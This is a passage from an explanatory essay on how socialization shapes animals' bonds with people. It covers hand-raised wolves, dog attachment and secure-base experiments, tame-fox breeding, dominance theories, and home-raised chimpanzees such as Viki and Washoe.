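Wolf pups need earlier and far more extensive contact with people than puppies do. Researchers in Budapest took wolf pups from their mothers at four to six days old, before their eyes had opened, and gave each to a foster parent. Ujfalussy, Kurys and colleagues (2017) describe the routine in *Differences in greeting behaviour towards humans with varying levels of familiarity*. The foster parent spent 22 to 24 hours a day with the pup, fed it from a bottle and carried it in a pouch to work, to school and on public transport. Later the pup walked on a leash. It met strangers, other animals and new objects every day, and its littermates two or three times a week. The carers avoided any contest or conflict with it. *Comparing the tractability of young hand-raised wolves (Canis lupus) and dogs* reports that most animals raised this way joined a mixed group of wolves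 and dogs at 8 to 10 weeks old, while four wolves joined at 24 weeks.

A Swedish team led by Christina Hansen Wheat kept litters of wolf pups together and raised them from ten days old (Hansen Wheat, Larsson and colleagues, 2022, *Human‐directed attachment behavior in wolves suggests standing ancestral variation*). Each year the pups had four or five carers, one of whom was always present for the first two months. The pups then spent more and more time without people, and by four months they were alone every other night. From eight weeks they met strangers through a fence, with a carer beside them, until they were used to groups of 10 to 15.

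The Swedish method is safer for the pups. In a later paper, *Commentary by Gácsi et al. (2023) highlights general misconceptions* (2023), Hansen Wheat, Larsson and colleagues call it unethical to raise such a social animal without constant access to its own kind. The method also lets a pup learn about wolves and people at the same time, as the ibises and the grouped kakapo learned about people and their own species. Its disadvantage is that no pup has a single human parent, which became important when the two teams disagreed about attachment.

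### Why the wolf's sensitive period opens so early

The biologist Kathryn Lord suggested that wolf pups begin exploring before they can see or hear. She tested seven wolf pups and 43 puppies every week with familiar and new smells, sounds and sights. According to the dog blog DoggyMom, both began to respond to smells at about two weeks, to sounds at four and to sights at six. But wolves started to walk about and explore without fear at two weeks and dogs at four, according to *Study may explain why wolves are forever wild* (Lathrop, 2013). Lord took this change as the start of the sensitive period, which lasts about four weeks in both.

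| | Sensitive period | Smell | Hearing | Sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | Weeks 2–6 | Throughout | Second half | Only at the very end |
| Dog | Weeks 4–8 | Throughout | Throughout | Second half |

During its socialization period, a wolf pup has to get to know the world mostly by smell. When it begins to hear and then to see, the new sounds and sights frighten it, and by the time it can see well it has almost stopped accepting new things. A puppy can use all its senses for the second half of this period. Lord thought that a puppy needs only about 90 minutes with a person or a horse between four and eight weeks of age to lose its fear of them. A wolf pup needs someone there day and night from before it is three weeks old, and still ends up more fearful than a dog.

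This would explain why people raising wolves have to start so early, but Lord studied only seven wolves, and her dates for dogs don't fit Freedman's results very well. Freedman's three-week-old puppies were already climbing on people, and his nine-week-olds could still get over their fear in a few days. Either the sensitive period in dogs lasts longer than four weeks, because it starts earlier, ends later or both, or a puppy's first exploration and its last chance to lose a fear are separate events. The difference between wolves and dogs could still be real.

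### Are hand-raised wolves attached to their carers?

The usual test of attachment comes from research on human infants. The animal goes through a set sequence of two-minute episodes that include meeting a stranger and being briefly separated from its carer, and it spends one episode alone. An attached animal should greet and follow its carer more than the stranger and stay near the door when its carer leaves, as adult pet dogs generally do.

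In *Attachment to humans*, Topál, Gácsi and colleagues (2005) tested how 16-week-old animals in Budapest responded to their carer and to a stranger. The 11 hand-raised dogs and 11 ordinary pet puppies favoured their carer, but the hand-raised wolves treated both people alike. Topál and colleagues concluded that dogs had evolved a capacity for attachment to people during domestication. Hall and colleagues (2015) then found that wolves aged three to seven weeks preferred their carer after being left alone for two minutes. The pups had shown no preference beforehand, but afterwards they greeted the carer more and stayed closer to her.

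Hansen Wheat and colleagues tested whether wolves lose their attachment to a carer as they grow up, which would reconcile the two earlier findings. They compared ten wolves with twelve Alaskan huskies, all 23 weeks old and raised in the same way. Both the wolves and the dogs greeted the carer more than the stranger, touched her more, followed her more when she left and explored more in her presence. So age can't explain why the Budapest wolves showed no preference. A better explanation may be that those wolves had moved to an animal park up to two months before the test, while the dogs in that study still lived with their carers.

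In *Comment on “Human‐directed attachment behaviour in wolves”* (2023), the Budapest researchers Gácsi, Miklósi and Topál objected that the Swedish animals knew the test room, which should be unfamiliar enough to worry them, and that the "carer" was one of several people who had raised them. Unlike the dogs, the wolves also crouched and tucked in their tails when the stranger came in. An animal afraid of one person will prefer almost anyone else, so a preference for the carer need not be attachment.

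Hansen Wheat and colleagues replied to the first objection that the wolves paced a great deal, so the test clearly did worry them, and that the carer was the person who had spent the most time with them. The pacing is also the most useful evidence on the point about fear. The wolves paced less when reunited with their carer than when completely alone, and fear of the stranger can't explain that difference because the stranger was absent both times. But in the opening episode, with only the carer in the room, the wolves had paced about as much as they later did alone. Her presence therefore calmed them only after a separation, which is less than one would expect of a secure attachment.

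To settle the question, researchers would have to offer wolves a choice between their main carer and another person they know well. Lenkei, Újváry and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adult, intensively socialized wolves show features of attachment behaviour to their handler* that dogs under stress can tell their owner from another familiar person. The Swedish wolves would have been ideal for this test because each had four or five carers.

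The two sides cite the same early experiment for different findings. In *Species-Specific Differences and Similarities in the Behavior*, Gácsi, Topál and colleagues gave 13 wolf pups and 11 puppies, all hand-raised, a choice between their carer and something else at three, four and five weeks old. Hansen Wheat's team cites the wolf pups' aggression and avoidance, while the Budapest team cites their preference for the carer, though a pup can show both.

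Researchers disagree much less about how wolf pups and puppies respond to strangers. In 2021 Hannah Salomons and colleagues compared 37 wolf pups with 44 retriever puppies between 5 and 18 weeks old. The wolves had been with people almost constantly since shortly after birth, while the puppies had lived mostly with their mothers and littermates. The puppies were still far more likely to approach an unfamiliar person. Because the wolves had had more human contact, heredity is the most likely reason for the difference.

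### Hand-raised wolves as adults

Wolves can stay attached for years to carers they know well. Ujfalussy and colleagues found that hand-raised wolves up to two years old still greeted their foster parents differently from other people. In Lenkei's experiment, socialized wolves more than a year and a half old reacted more when their handler walked away than when a stranger did. When Fox wrote, all the wolves, coyotes, jackals and foxes he had raised, which were up to four years old, were still attached to him or to whoever had reared them.

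They became less accepting of everyone else. Fox's wolves greeted strangers until they were a year old, then became wary. After he was two, the male began threatening some visitors, all of them men, and at three he tried to attack a student. Another female was afraid of unfamiliar men from the age of five or six months, but still accepted women and young children six years later. *Dogs, but Not Wolves, Lose Their Sensitivity Toward Novelty With Age* found a similar difference between the species in how 13 wolves and 12 dogs raised by Hansen Wheat's team responded to new objects.

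A different hand-raised wolf attacked Fox himself while he was filming a television programme. The wolf's female companion was in heat and had displayed to Fox through the cage, and the male had repeatedly come between them and threatened him. When both wolves were let out, the male attacked. Fox thought the male saw him as a sexual rival. This is his interpretation of a single incident, but it is consistent with the female's courtship display toward a human. If he is right, the wolf attacked because it treated people as wolves, and better socialization would not have prevented it.

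In June 2012, wolves at Kolmården, a Swedish wildlife park, killed a keeper who was alone in their enclosure, even though staff had socialized them to people. Cases like this show that hand-rearing doesn't make an adult wolf safe, but they aren't enough to compare the risk with that of dogs, because few people keep wolves and nobody counts the hours they spend with them.

Adult wolves can also be socialized to people. Fox cites Jerome Woolpy, who socialized captive wild adults with six months of careful handling. These wolves stayed sociable when they later had less contact with people, whereas wolves socialized only as pups became fearful again. Woolpy reasoned that pups can't learn to cope with their fear of the unfamiliar because it hasn't fully developed. Adults have to get used to people while they are afraid of them, and what they learn then lasts. Lorenz claimed almost the reverse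 for geese, that only their earliest learning was permanent.

### Foxes selected for tameness

Fox's red foxes were the least sociable of the animals he raised. They were wary of strangers by four months, and only one ever greeted anyone other than the person who had reared it. Yet in Siberia, a silver-coated farm variety of red fox runs up to strangers, whining and wagging its tail, despite hardly any early contact with people.

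The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness in 1959, starting with about 130 from fur farms. His team tested each cub from the age of one month by offering it food and trying to stroke it. They let only the tamest foxes breed, roughly a fifth of the females and a smaller share of the males. The foxes lived in cages and had only brief contact with people, so that their tameness would reflect genes rather than training. Lyudmila Trut, who took over the project, reported in 1999 that the friendliest class, foxes that actively sought human contact, made up 18 per cent of cubs in the tenth generation and 35 per cent in the twentieth.

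Selection also gave cubs more time to get used to people. Ordinary farm foxes begin to show fear of new things at about six weeks, but the selected foxes do so at nine weeks or later. They also open their eyes and respond to sounds slightly earlier. Both changes give a cub longer to see and hear the world before it becomes afraid, which is the advantage Lord thinks dogs have over wolves.

To check whether the cubs were learning tameness from their mothers, the researchers bred a second line for aggression and swapped young between the two lines. Cubs from the aggressive line stayed aggressive when tame mothers raised them, even when researchers had transferred them to a tame mother as embryos. The foster mother made little difference, unlike with Kendrick's sheep and goats. But she was also a fox, and the cubs had inherited a reaction to people, not a preference for a species.

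Kathryn Lord and others have since pointed out that the founding foxes were not wild. Their ancestors came from Canadian fur farms, where breeders had probably favoured calmer animals for decades. This makes the experiment a poor model of how quickly people could have tamed wolves, but it doesn't weaken the comparison between selected and unselected foxes from the same farms. Heredity can produce much of the tameness that hand-rearing does, and it also makes animals tame with strangers, which hand-rearing has never reliably done in wolves.

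## What kind of bond dogs have with people

A dog that is at ease with people could still see its owner in several ways. The owner may be roughly what a parent is to a small child, someone whose presence makes a strange place feel safe. The owner may instead be a member of the dog's own group, in a role another dog could fill equally well, or just a useful companion of another species who provides food and opens doors.

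These readings lead to different predictions. If the owner is like a parent, the owner's presence alone should calm the dog, and a stranger's should not have the same effect. If people are group members like any other, a familiar dog should be about as comforting as a familiar person. If the owner is only useful, the dog should care more about who has the food than about who is in the room.

### The stranger-and-separation test

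The psychologist Mary Ainsworth developed the separation test in the 1960s to study infants and their mothers, and researchers later used it on hand-raised wolves. Infants explore more freely when their mother is present, which psychologists call the secure base effect. Ainsworth considered this effect the most important part of attachment.

In *Attachment behavior in dogs (Canis familiaris)*, Topál, Miklósi and colleagues (1998) adapted the test for adult dogs and tried it on 51 dogs and their owners. Their version has seven episodes in an unfamiliar room.

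| Episode | Who is with the dog |
|---|---|
| 1 | Owner |
| 2 | Owner and stranger |
| 3 | Stranger |
| 4 | Owner |
| 5 | Nobody |
| 6 | Stranger |
| 7 | Owner |

The dogs behaved towards their owners much as attached infants do towards their mothers. Sex, age, breed and living conditions made no difference to most of the measures. Individual dogs varied a great deal on three dimensions, which the researchers called anxiety, acceptance and attachment, and they fell into five groups.

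In *Owners as a secure base for their dogs* (Mariti and Gazzano, 2013), 40 dogs played and explored more when their owners were present. A similar result in wolves was hard to interpret because the wolves feared the stranger. Fear is unlikely to be the whole explanation in dogs, since these dogs showed no fear of the stranger.

### Does the order of episodes explain the result?

The owner is always the first person in the room with the dog. Dogs explore a new room most at the beginning and then lose interest, so the owner could look like a secure base just by being there first.

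Rehn, McGowan and Keeling (2013), in *Evaluating the Strange Situation Procedure (SSP) to Assess the Bond between Dogs*, checked this with 12 laboratory beagles. Each dog took a six-episode version of the test twice, once with a familiar person and a stranger and once with two strangers. In the second case, one stranger did exactly what the familiar person had done, in the same order.

The beagles explored in a median of 18 per cent of the observations with a familiar person, compared with 8 per cent with a stranger. This may not be a secure base effect, because when both people were strangers, the dogs also explored more with the one who took the familiar person's place. They explored no more with the familiar person than with that stand-in.

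The beagles did make more contact with the familiar person than with any stranger when she came back into the room. Rehn and colleagues therefore recommend looking at reunions, or varying the order of the episodes between dogs. Palmer and Custance had already varied the order with pet dogs and owners, and the dogs still explored and played more with their owner. So order can produce a false secure base effect, but it doesn't explain all the evidence for a real one. In addition, the beagles' familiar person was a researcher who had worked with them for nearly two years, not an owner they lived with.

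### Owners, strangers and a toy full of sausage

If an owner provides security, the effect should also appear outside this test. Horn, Huber and Range (2013), in *The Importance of the Secure Base Effect for Domestic Dogs*, gave 20 pet dogs toys with sausage inside and measured how long each dog worked at the toys in five minutes. The owner either encouraged the dog, sat silently in opaque sunglasses or waited in the next room. An experimenter was always present.

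The dogs worked for longer when their owner was in the room. Encouragement from the owner made no significant difference, so the dogs were not just following instructions. Dogs that were more upset by separation in an earlier test did not lose more interest in the toy than the other dogs did.

A second experiment, with 26 dogs, added a silent stranger in the owner's chair. The dogs did not work significantly longer with the stranger than with only the experimenter. Horn and colleagues conclude that the effect is specific to the owner, but the difference between the silent owner and the silent stranger was not statistically significant either. The sunglasses may have contributed to this, because the dogs spent a lot of time beside their strangely unresponsive owners.

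Cimarelli, Schindlbauer and colleagues (2021), in *Secure base effect in former shelter dogs and other family dogs*, repeated the experiment with 48 dogs and a better design. The owner and the stranger each stayed silent in one trial and encouraged the dog in another, and the silent owner could read a magazine and pet the dog. This time the dogs clearly worked longer with their owner than with a stranger, whether or not the person encouraged them. In another experiment, with 24 dogs and no experimenter in the room, the dogs worked no longer with a stranger than they did alone.

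In the experiment with 24 dogs, the dogs explored the room less with their owner than when they were alone, which does not fit neatly with the idea of a secure base. Cimarelli and colleagues suggest that some exploration is a sign of distress, as when a dog looks for a way out. A simpler reason may also be that dogs busy with a toy have less time to explore. Either way, more exploration does not always mean that a dog feels safer, which is a problem for any attachment test that relies on it.

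### How quickly a dog can form a new bond

For *Attachment Behavior of Adult Dogs (Canis familiaris) Living at Rescue Centers* (2001), Gácsi, Topál and colleagues tested 60 shelter dogs. A person had handled 40 of the dogs for ten minutes on three occasions, and then took the owner's role in the test. The other 20 met two unfamiliar people. Half an hour of handling was enough for dogs to show attachment-like behaviour towards the handler.

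The shelter result could mean that dogs attach to people very quickly, especially if they have been short of company, or that the test detects a much weaker preference than the bond between a child and a parent. Wynne (2021), in *The Indispensable Dog*, points out that nobody would expect a human child to form a secure attachment that fast. The result does not show how long the preference lasted, or whether the dogs would have cared if another kind person had replaced the handler a week later.

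Dogs that change homes give a better idea of how lasting bonds form. Half the dogs in the toy experiments had come from shelters, and most of these were more than a year old when their current owners adopted them. The shelter dogs were warier than the others and spent less time on the toys, but their owners' presence helped them about as much. Cimarelli and colleagues also describe guide dogs, which live with a puppy walker, then a trainer and finally a blind owner. These dogs responded to either of their first two carers in much the same way as to a stranger, but later responded very differently to their blind owner than to strangers.

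A dog needs contact with people as a puppy to accept them easily, but it can apparently become attached to a particular person at almost any age. This is very different from a gosling's attachment to the first creature it follows. It also differs from a small child's usual situation, although adopted children form new attachments too.

### Comfort from people and from other dogs

Findings on dogs that live together are among the hardest to reconcile with the view that dogs treat people as group members. Tuber, Hennessy and colleagues (1996), in *Behavioral and Glucocorticoid Responses of Adult Domestic Dogs (Canis familiaris) to Companionship*, studied long-standing pairs of kennel mates. When one dog was away for four hours, the other's behaviour and stress hormones did not change. In a strange place, the dogs became restless and their stress hormones rose as much with their kennel mate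 as without it. Neither happened when their human caretaker was with them.

Hennessy (1997), in *Hypothalamic-pituitary-adrenal response to brief social separation*, argues from work on several species that separation raises stress hormones in animals that are attached to each other, but has little effect on animals that merely get along. By this standard, the kennel mates were not attached. But comparing the other dog with the caretaker in the strange place was not quite fair, because the dog was probably worried too, while the caretaker knew what was going on. A calm dog that already knew the room might have been more reassuring.

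Dogs notice when a companion disappears. In a small study, *The effect of conspecific removal on the behaviour and physiology*, Walker, Waran and Phillips (2014) separated 12 shelter dogs that had lived in pairs. The dogs' behaviour changed for the worse, and the level of an antibody in their faeces rose, which can be a sign of stress. But their cortisol did not change significantly.

Pet dogs that live together show a similar difference between human and canine company. *Intraspecific attachment in adult domestic dogs (Canis familiaris)* (Mariti, Sighieri and Gazzano, 2014) describes a version of the separation test in which 22 dogs had a housemate dog in the owner's role. The dogs whined less and spent less time trying to get through the door with their housemate than alone. An unfamiliar woman also calmed them, and they sought more contact with her than with the housemate. Neither familiarity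 nor attachment to a particular person can explain this preference, so dogs may also have learned that people in general are good to be near when something is wrong.

*Intraspecific and Interspecific Attachment between Cohabitant Dogs and Human Caregivers* (Sipple, Thielke and colleagues, 2021) compared dogs' bonds with their human carers and with the dogs they lived with. Most dogs met the criteria for an infant-like attachment to their carer, but most did not meet them for the other dog. The bonds between dogs looked more like those between human siblings.

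Cimarelli, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2019), in *Pet dogs' relationships vary rather individually than according to partner's species*, found that dogs generally looked to their owner for guidance more than to another dog in the household, but that some had a stronger affectionate bond with the other dog. Being comforted by someone is different from enjoying their company, so an experiment that measures only comfort will make people look more important to dogs than one that also measures play.

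### What owners think their dogs are

Turcsán, Ujfalussy and colleagues (2025), in *Similarities and differences between dog–human and human–human relationships*, asked 717 Hungarian dog owners to rate their relationship with their dog and with the people closest to them. The questions covered 13 qualities, such as companionship, nurturance, conflict and who is in charge. To find out which human relationship was most like the one with the dog, the researchers calculated a distance for each owner:

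d = √[(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + … + (p₁₃ − q₁₃)²]

Here p is the owner's score for the dog on each quality and q is the score for the person. If the scores differed by one point on four qualities and matched on the other nine, the distance would be √4, or 2.

On average, owners rated their relationship with their dog as most like their relationship with a child, followed by those with a romantic partner, a best friend and their closest relative. The differences among the last three were small. Owners gave dogs and children similar ratings for affection and support, but reported less conflict with the dog and even more control over it than over a child. The bond with the dog did not exactly match any of the human relationships. Only about a hundred owners rated both a child and a dog, because the first round of the survey did not include the question about children.

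Turcsán and colleagues also found no sign that owners use dogs to make up for bad relationships with people. Owners' ratings of their dog either rose with their ratings of people or were unrelated to them. But most participants were women who had volunteered through social media, and they were describing their favourite dog. Two other Hungarian surveys that the researchers cite show how much recruitment can matter. In a sample of volunteers, 62 per cent agreed that their dog was more important to them than any human, compared with 12 per cent in a representative sample.

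Some owners also value a dog because it isn't human. In *Perceived costs and benefits of companion dog keeping*, 15.2 per cent of owners mentioned the pleasure of a relationship with another species. None of this is evidence of how dogs see their owners. A dog whose owner calls it "my baby" may see that person as a parent figure or only as a source of food.

### The pack model

According to a popular theory of dog training, a dog treats the household as a wolf pack and tries to rise in rank unless its owner acts as the leader. Owners who follow it eat before the dog and go through doors first. The theory owes much to Rudolf Schenkel's 1947 study of captive wolves, which competed for status in an enclosure they could not leave. The wolf biologist David Mech later pointed out that a wild pack is usually a breeding pair with its offspring, so its leaders are mostly parents. Even if dogs did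 treat people as a wolf pack, that would not show whether they saw their owner as a leader to challenge or as a parent.

Dominance itself is real. In the study of animal behaviour, it means that some individuals regularly get first access to limited resources such as food and mates. It need not involve fighting. Researchers have found hierarchies among free-living dogs in Italy, Spain and India. John Bradshaw and colleagues disputed this in 2009 with data from a group of neutered males, but Wynne replies that some of those dogs formed a clear rank order, and that well-fed neutered males have little to compete for.

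Dogs are stricter about rank with one another than wolves are. When researchers gave a carcass to similarly raised groups of dogs and wolves, low-ranking wolves ate nearly as much as high-ranking ones, but high-ranking dogs kept the others away. In another experiment, two animals had to pull on strings at the same time to get food. Pairs of wolves managed this and pairs of dogs did not, although some pet dogs succeeded after a lot of training. With a human partner, dogs did about as well as hand-reared wolves.

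Wynne suggests that dogs respond to signals of rank and don't need to recognize species. A raised posture signals high rank in both dogs and people, and a dog licks the mouth of a superior. A person who stands over a dog, strokes its head and accepts its licks is therefore constantly exchanging signals of rank with it. People also control the dog's food, movements and chances to mate more completely than any dog could. Wynne calls this "super-dominance" and thinks it could explain why dogs defer to people but compete with other dogs. A guard dog reared with sheep could also respond to rank without knowing what a sheep is.

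This is a much better theory than the trainers' version, and it doesn't support bullying a dog. A trainer who hands out treats has more of this kind of control than one who insists on going through the door first. The theory predicts that dogs will respond differently to people depending on their height and control over resources, which researchers could test. It doesn't explain as easily why the unfamiliar woman comforted dogs better than their housemates did, since she controlled nothing they needed, unless dogs expect all people to be in charge.

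### Can dogs tell dogs from people?

Dogs can recognize other dogs by sight, even though breeds look very different. Dominique Autier-Dérian and colleagues (2013), in *Visual discrimination of species in dogs*, trained nine pet dogs to choose between two pictures on computer screens for a reward. They then showed the dogs many new pairs, each with a dog's head and another mammal's, sometimes a human's. All nine dogs learned to put the various breeds and crossbreeds in one category. They could also learn to choose the picture that was not a dog.

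This shows that dogs can tell species apart, but they may not always do so when they meet someone, so Wynne could still be right about everyday behaviour. It also doesn't show which species a dog would group itself with.

Brain scans also suggest that the difference between a dog and a person matters to dogs. For *Comparative brain imaging reveals analogous and divergent patterns of species and face sensitivity in humans and dogs* (2020), Nóra Bunford and colleagues showed 20 dogs and 30 people short films of dog and human heads, from the front and from behind. Parts of the dogs' visual cortex responded more to dogs than to humans, but the researchers found no area that responded more to faces than to the backs of heads. In people, the difference between front and back mattered much more. Earlier scans had found areas in dogs' brains that responded more to faces than to objects, but those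 areas may have been responding to other differences between faces and objects.

A dog's brain could respond more strongly to other dogs because of an inborn bias, early life with a litter, or the importance of predicting what an approaching dog will do next. A stronger response therefore doesn't mean that the dog feels it is a dog.

Dogs that have lived with people all their lives ordinarily mate with other dogs, and breeders rely on this. Free-ranging females usually have several partners and may prefer some males to others. A dog mounting someone's leg is weak evidence of sexual interest in people, because dogs also mount one another in play, where it can signal rank. A strong bond with people can therefore coexist with a normal choice of mate. But most dogs start life among other dogs, so this doesn't show that a dog reared without them would choose the same way.

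### Oxytocin and eye contact

Oxytocin is a hormone involved in birth, nursing and social bonds. In *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human-dog bonds* (2015), Miho Nagasawa and colleagues proposed that dogs and owners raise each other's oxytocin by looking at each other, as mothers and infants may do. They measured the hormone in urine before and after owners spent half an hour with their dogs. It rose in the eight dogs that looked at their owners longest, and in those dogs' owners. Hand-reared wolves rarely looked their owners in the eye, and the researchers found no such effect in them.

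In a second experiment, the researchers sprayed oxytocin or salt water into dogs' noses. Female dogs given oxytocin looked at their owners for longer, and the owners' own oxytocin then rose. Male dogs did not respond this way. A loop between gaze and oxytocin that works only in females would be a poor general explanation of why people and dogs bond. The comparison with a few wolves also can't show that the loop evolved during domestication, because wolves and dogs differ in many other ways that affect how they look at people.

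Later results have been mixed. In *The Role of Oxytocin in the Dog–Owner Relationship* (2019), Sarah Marshall-Pescini and colleagues also measured urinary oxytocin before and after a friendly interaction, but did not find the expected rise in dogs or owners. Oxytocin sprays have had only limited effects on how pet dogs behave towards their owners in attachment tests. The hormone may still contribute to the bond, but the evidence for a loop involving eye contact is weak.

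Even a reliable oxytocin loop would not show that the owner is like a parent. In *Oxytocin promotes social bonding in dogs* (2014), Teresa Romero and colleagues found that an oxytocin spray made dogs friendlier to other dogs as well as to their owners. Oxytocin is also involved in bonds between mates in some species. In *Is this love?* (2021), Scandurra, Pinelli and colleagues compare dogs' attachment to human romance, because female Labradors were more sociable than males in the separation test and seemed more affected by the owner's absence. This sex difference is weak evidence for the comparison with romance, but dogs' attachment can be compared to bonds other than an infant's.

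### Which readings remain

The idea that dogs take people for dogs fits the evidence least well. Dogs can tell the two apart, mate with dogs, and usually find a person more comforting than a dog they have lived with for years. It is much harder to rule out the idea that dogs treat people as members of a mixed group who hold a special position in it. Wynne's super-dominance and the idea that dogs treat people as parents often predict the same behaviour, because a parent is also a group member and controls the food.

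In the toy experiments, a silent owner helped as much as an encouraging one, and the food was in the toy. This counts against the idea that an owner is just useful at that moment. But the dog has learned over years that good things happen when its owner is around, which could make even a silent owner reassuring. A useful test would be to study homes where one person feeds the dog and another spends more time with it. If the dog is worried in a strange room and goes to the person who never feeds it, food can't be the main reason for the bond.

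## Chimpanzees raised as children in human homes

Some chimpanzees raised by people learned to sort photographs or to use signs from American Sign Language, and two of them seemed to show which species they thought they belonged to. Viki put a photograph of herself with photographs of people, and Washoe called other chimpanzees "black bugs". People have cited both stories as evidence that a chimpanzee brought up like a child will think it is human.

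### Five upbringings

The five best-known chimpanzees raised this way had quite different childhoods.

| Chimpanzee | Age on arrival | Time with people | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gua | 7½ months | 9 months | Her foster parents returned her to a research station |
| Viki | A few days | About 6 years | She died |
| Washoe | 8–14 months | 4 years and 4 months | Many of her carers were graduating and leaving |
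| Lucy | 2 days | More than 10 years | She had become too strong and destructive |
| Nim | About 2 weeks | Nearly 4 years | He had become too hard to manage |

The psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised the chimpanzee Gua alongside their son Donald, who was ten months old when the experiment began in 1931. They wanted to separate the effects of heredity and upbringing (Persson, 2008, *Pictorial Primates*). They had trouble finding a young enough ape and even considered joining an expedition to Sumatra to get an orangutan (Kellogg, 1933, *The Ape and the Child*). They dressed Gua in baby clothes and encouraged her to walk upright. She never learned to say "papa", but Donald copied several of her calls.

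Keith and Catherine Hayes took the chimpanzee Viki home in the late 1940s and spent years teaching her to speak. She learned to say four words, hoarsely: "mama", "papa", "cup" and "up". ePsych's *VS-1* notes that she also gave the bark that chimpanzees make at food, although she had presumably never heard it from the Hayeses. Galahs reared by pink cockatoos similarly kept some of their own species' calls.

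Washoe was born in West Africa, and the US Air Force had her before Allen and Beatrix Gardner adopted her in June 1966, according to Friends of Washoe. *How Animals Communicate* describes her home as a trailer in the Gardners' backyard in Nevada, with its own kitchen and toilet, where someone kept her company during all her waking hours and spoke to her only in signs.

Lucy lived with the psychotherapist Maurice Temerlin, his wife Jane and their son. At seven she had never seen another chimpanzee. Persson doubts that her upbringing was much like a child's, since the Temerlins had to make the house chimpanzee-proof, never fully toilet-trained her and let her drink gin. The psychologist Herbert Terrace used another chimpanzee, Nim, to test whether a chimpanzee could learn language. Nim moved between several homes and had about 60 carers, few of whom could sign well.

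Only Viki and Lucy spent nearly all their early lives in one human family. Gua had spent seven months with her mother, and Washoe had probably spent some months with hers before she was captured. Lucy was the only one of the five to reach sexual maturity in a human home, so these cases provide very little evidence about how this upbringing affects the choice of a mate.

### Viki's photograph

The Hayeses taught Viki to sort snapshots into a pile of humans and a pile of animals. When someone added Viki's own photograph to the stack, she put it on the human pile. Gallup (1977), in *Self-Recognition in Primates*, cites a 1971 chapter by Keith Hayes and Catherine Nissen (formerly Catherine Hayes) for this account. He describes it as an informal experiment and does not say how many pictures Viki sorted or how many mistakes she made.

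In a fuller version of the story, Viki also put a photograph of her father, a chimpanzee, among the animals. Gallup doesn't mention this. He suggests that Viki may have thought she was human, or that she may have noticed that chimpanzees look more like people than like other animals. The second explanation is much less likely if she did put her father with the animals.

Even the fuller version involves only two photographs. A chimpanzee that sorted them at random would put its own picture with the humans half the time, and would put both pictures where Viki did a quarter of the time. Viki was better than random at recognizing pictures, but she made mistakes. Persson reports that in formal tests at about age five, she matched pictures to objects correctly 95 per cent of the time in the easiest condition and 80 per cent in the hardest. The Hayeses looked for a pattern in her errors with realistic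 pictures and found only that she hadn't been paying attention. If she was about as accurate when sorting humans and animals, she would have misplaced between one picture in 20 and one in five, and her own photograph could have been one of them.

If Viki had a reason for putting her own photograph with the humans, it could have been what else was in the picture. A snapshot of her might show clothes or furniture, whereas one of her father would probably show a bare adult chimpanzee in a cage. This is a realistic worry, because the Gardners had to keep the backgrounds of their photographs plain to stop their chimpanzees from naming things in them. Colour could also have mattered if a young chimpanzee's pale face looked more like a human's than an adult's dark one did.

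Viki may also have sorted by familiarity. Her own face would have been familiar if she had seen it in mirrors or other snapshots, and her father was presumably a stranger. This explanation would be weaker if the human pile contained many people she had never met. Whoever slipped the photograph into the stack may also have given her an unintended hint, for instance by looking at one of the piles. Gallup doesn't say in his account whether anyone prevented this.

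Another young chimpanzee, Christine, pointed to pictures of other apes when her owner showed them to her and asked, "Where is Christine?" Persson calls these observations informal, and Christine may just have learned that this was the right answer. But her pointing is about as good evidence that she knew she was an ape as Viki's photograph is that Viki thought she was human.

A better version of the test would use many face-only photographs of the chimpanzee itself and of familiar and unfamiliar chimpanzees and people. The experimenter would not be able to see which picture the chimpanzee was holding.

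### "Black bugs"

Gallup's statement that Washoe had called other chimpanzees "black bugs" came from a 1974 book by the journalist Eugene Linden. *Chimpanzees’ Use of Sign Language* (1993), a chapter by Washoe's research team in *The Great Ape Project*, gives a fuller account. In 1970, when she was about five, Washoe travelled under sedation to a primate institute in Oklahoma. She woke in a cage, and the adult chimpanzees in the next cages began to scream and bang. A human friend who had stayed with her asked in signs what the other chimpanzees were, and she answered "black cats" and "black bugs".

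According to the chapter, this means that she saw the chimpanzees as inferior and unlike herself. She did dislike cats, which she chased out of the garden, and bugs, which she flicked away. But she had just woken up in a strange cage surrounded by screaming animals, and might have insulted them whatever species she thought she was. As an adult, she signed "dirty" at people and chimpanzees who annoyed her.

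Washoe may have meant "black cat" as a description of the other chimpanzees, not an insult. She had only about 130 signs, and probably none for a chimpanzee, so she had to combine signs she knew. Lucy did this too, calling a watermelon "candy drink" and a radish "cry hurt food". When Washoe made mistakes in picture tests, she often gave the name of something similar, such as "dog" for a cat. "Black cat" could therefore have been her best attempt at naming a dark, hairy animal.

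The answer also came from one conversation with one person, who had to interpret the signs. The Gardners had given Washoe vocabulary tests in which the person recording her answer couldn't see the picture, but no such check was possible here. Washoe was born in the wild, so she had met her own species before, although the chapter describes this as the first time. Her later behaviour is easier to interpret. She soon began to mother the younger chimpanzees, and once climbed over an electric fence to pull one she hardly knew out of a moat. If "black bugs" did express a view of what she was, it didn't affect her choice of company much for long.

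### What mirrors can show

To test whether chimpanzees recognize themselves, Gallup gave wild-born chimpanzees a full-length mirror for ten days. At first they threatened and called to their reflection, but after two or three days they used the mirror to groom places they couldn't otherwise see and to pick food from their teeth. Gallup then anaesthetized them and painted odourless red dye on one eyebrow ridge and the opposite ear. After waking, they touched the marks more than 25 times as often with the mirror as without it. Chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror ignored the marks.

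He and his colleagues then compared wild-born chimpanzees with others that had grown up alone in a laboratory. The wild-born animals touched the marks 13.5 times as often. The isolated ones stared at the mirror throughout but never used it to examine themselves. The researchers tested three more isolated chimpanzees, none of which recognized itself. Two of them then lived together for three months and began to show signs of self-recognition, while the third stayed alone and did not.

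Gallup suggests that a chimpanzee needs to see itself from another's point of view to develop an idea of itself. He thinks this idea might become distorted if the others are all human. But he concedes that isolation may simply have made the animals worse at learning, and growing up alone is very different from growing up in a family. He also notes that many home-raised chimpanzees recognize themselves in mirrors but avoid other chimpanzees. Human company therefore seems to be enough for self-recognition, which doesn't require a chimpanzee to know what species it is.

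Lucy once came across a magazine picture of herself with her cat, which had died three months earlier. She stared at it for about 20 minutes, repeatedly signing "Lucy cat". This suggests that she recognized herself, but it doesn't show whether she saw herself as a chimpanzee or a human.

### Preferring human faces

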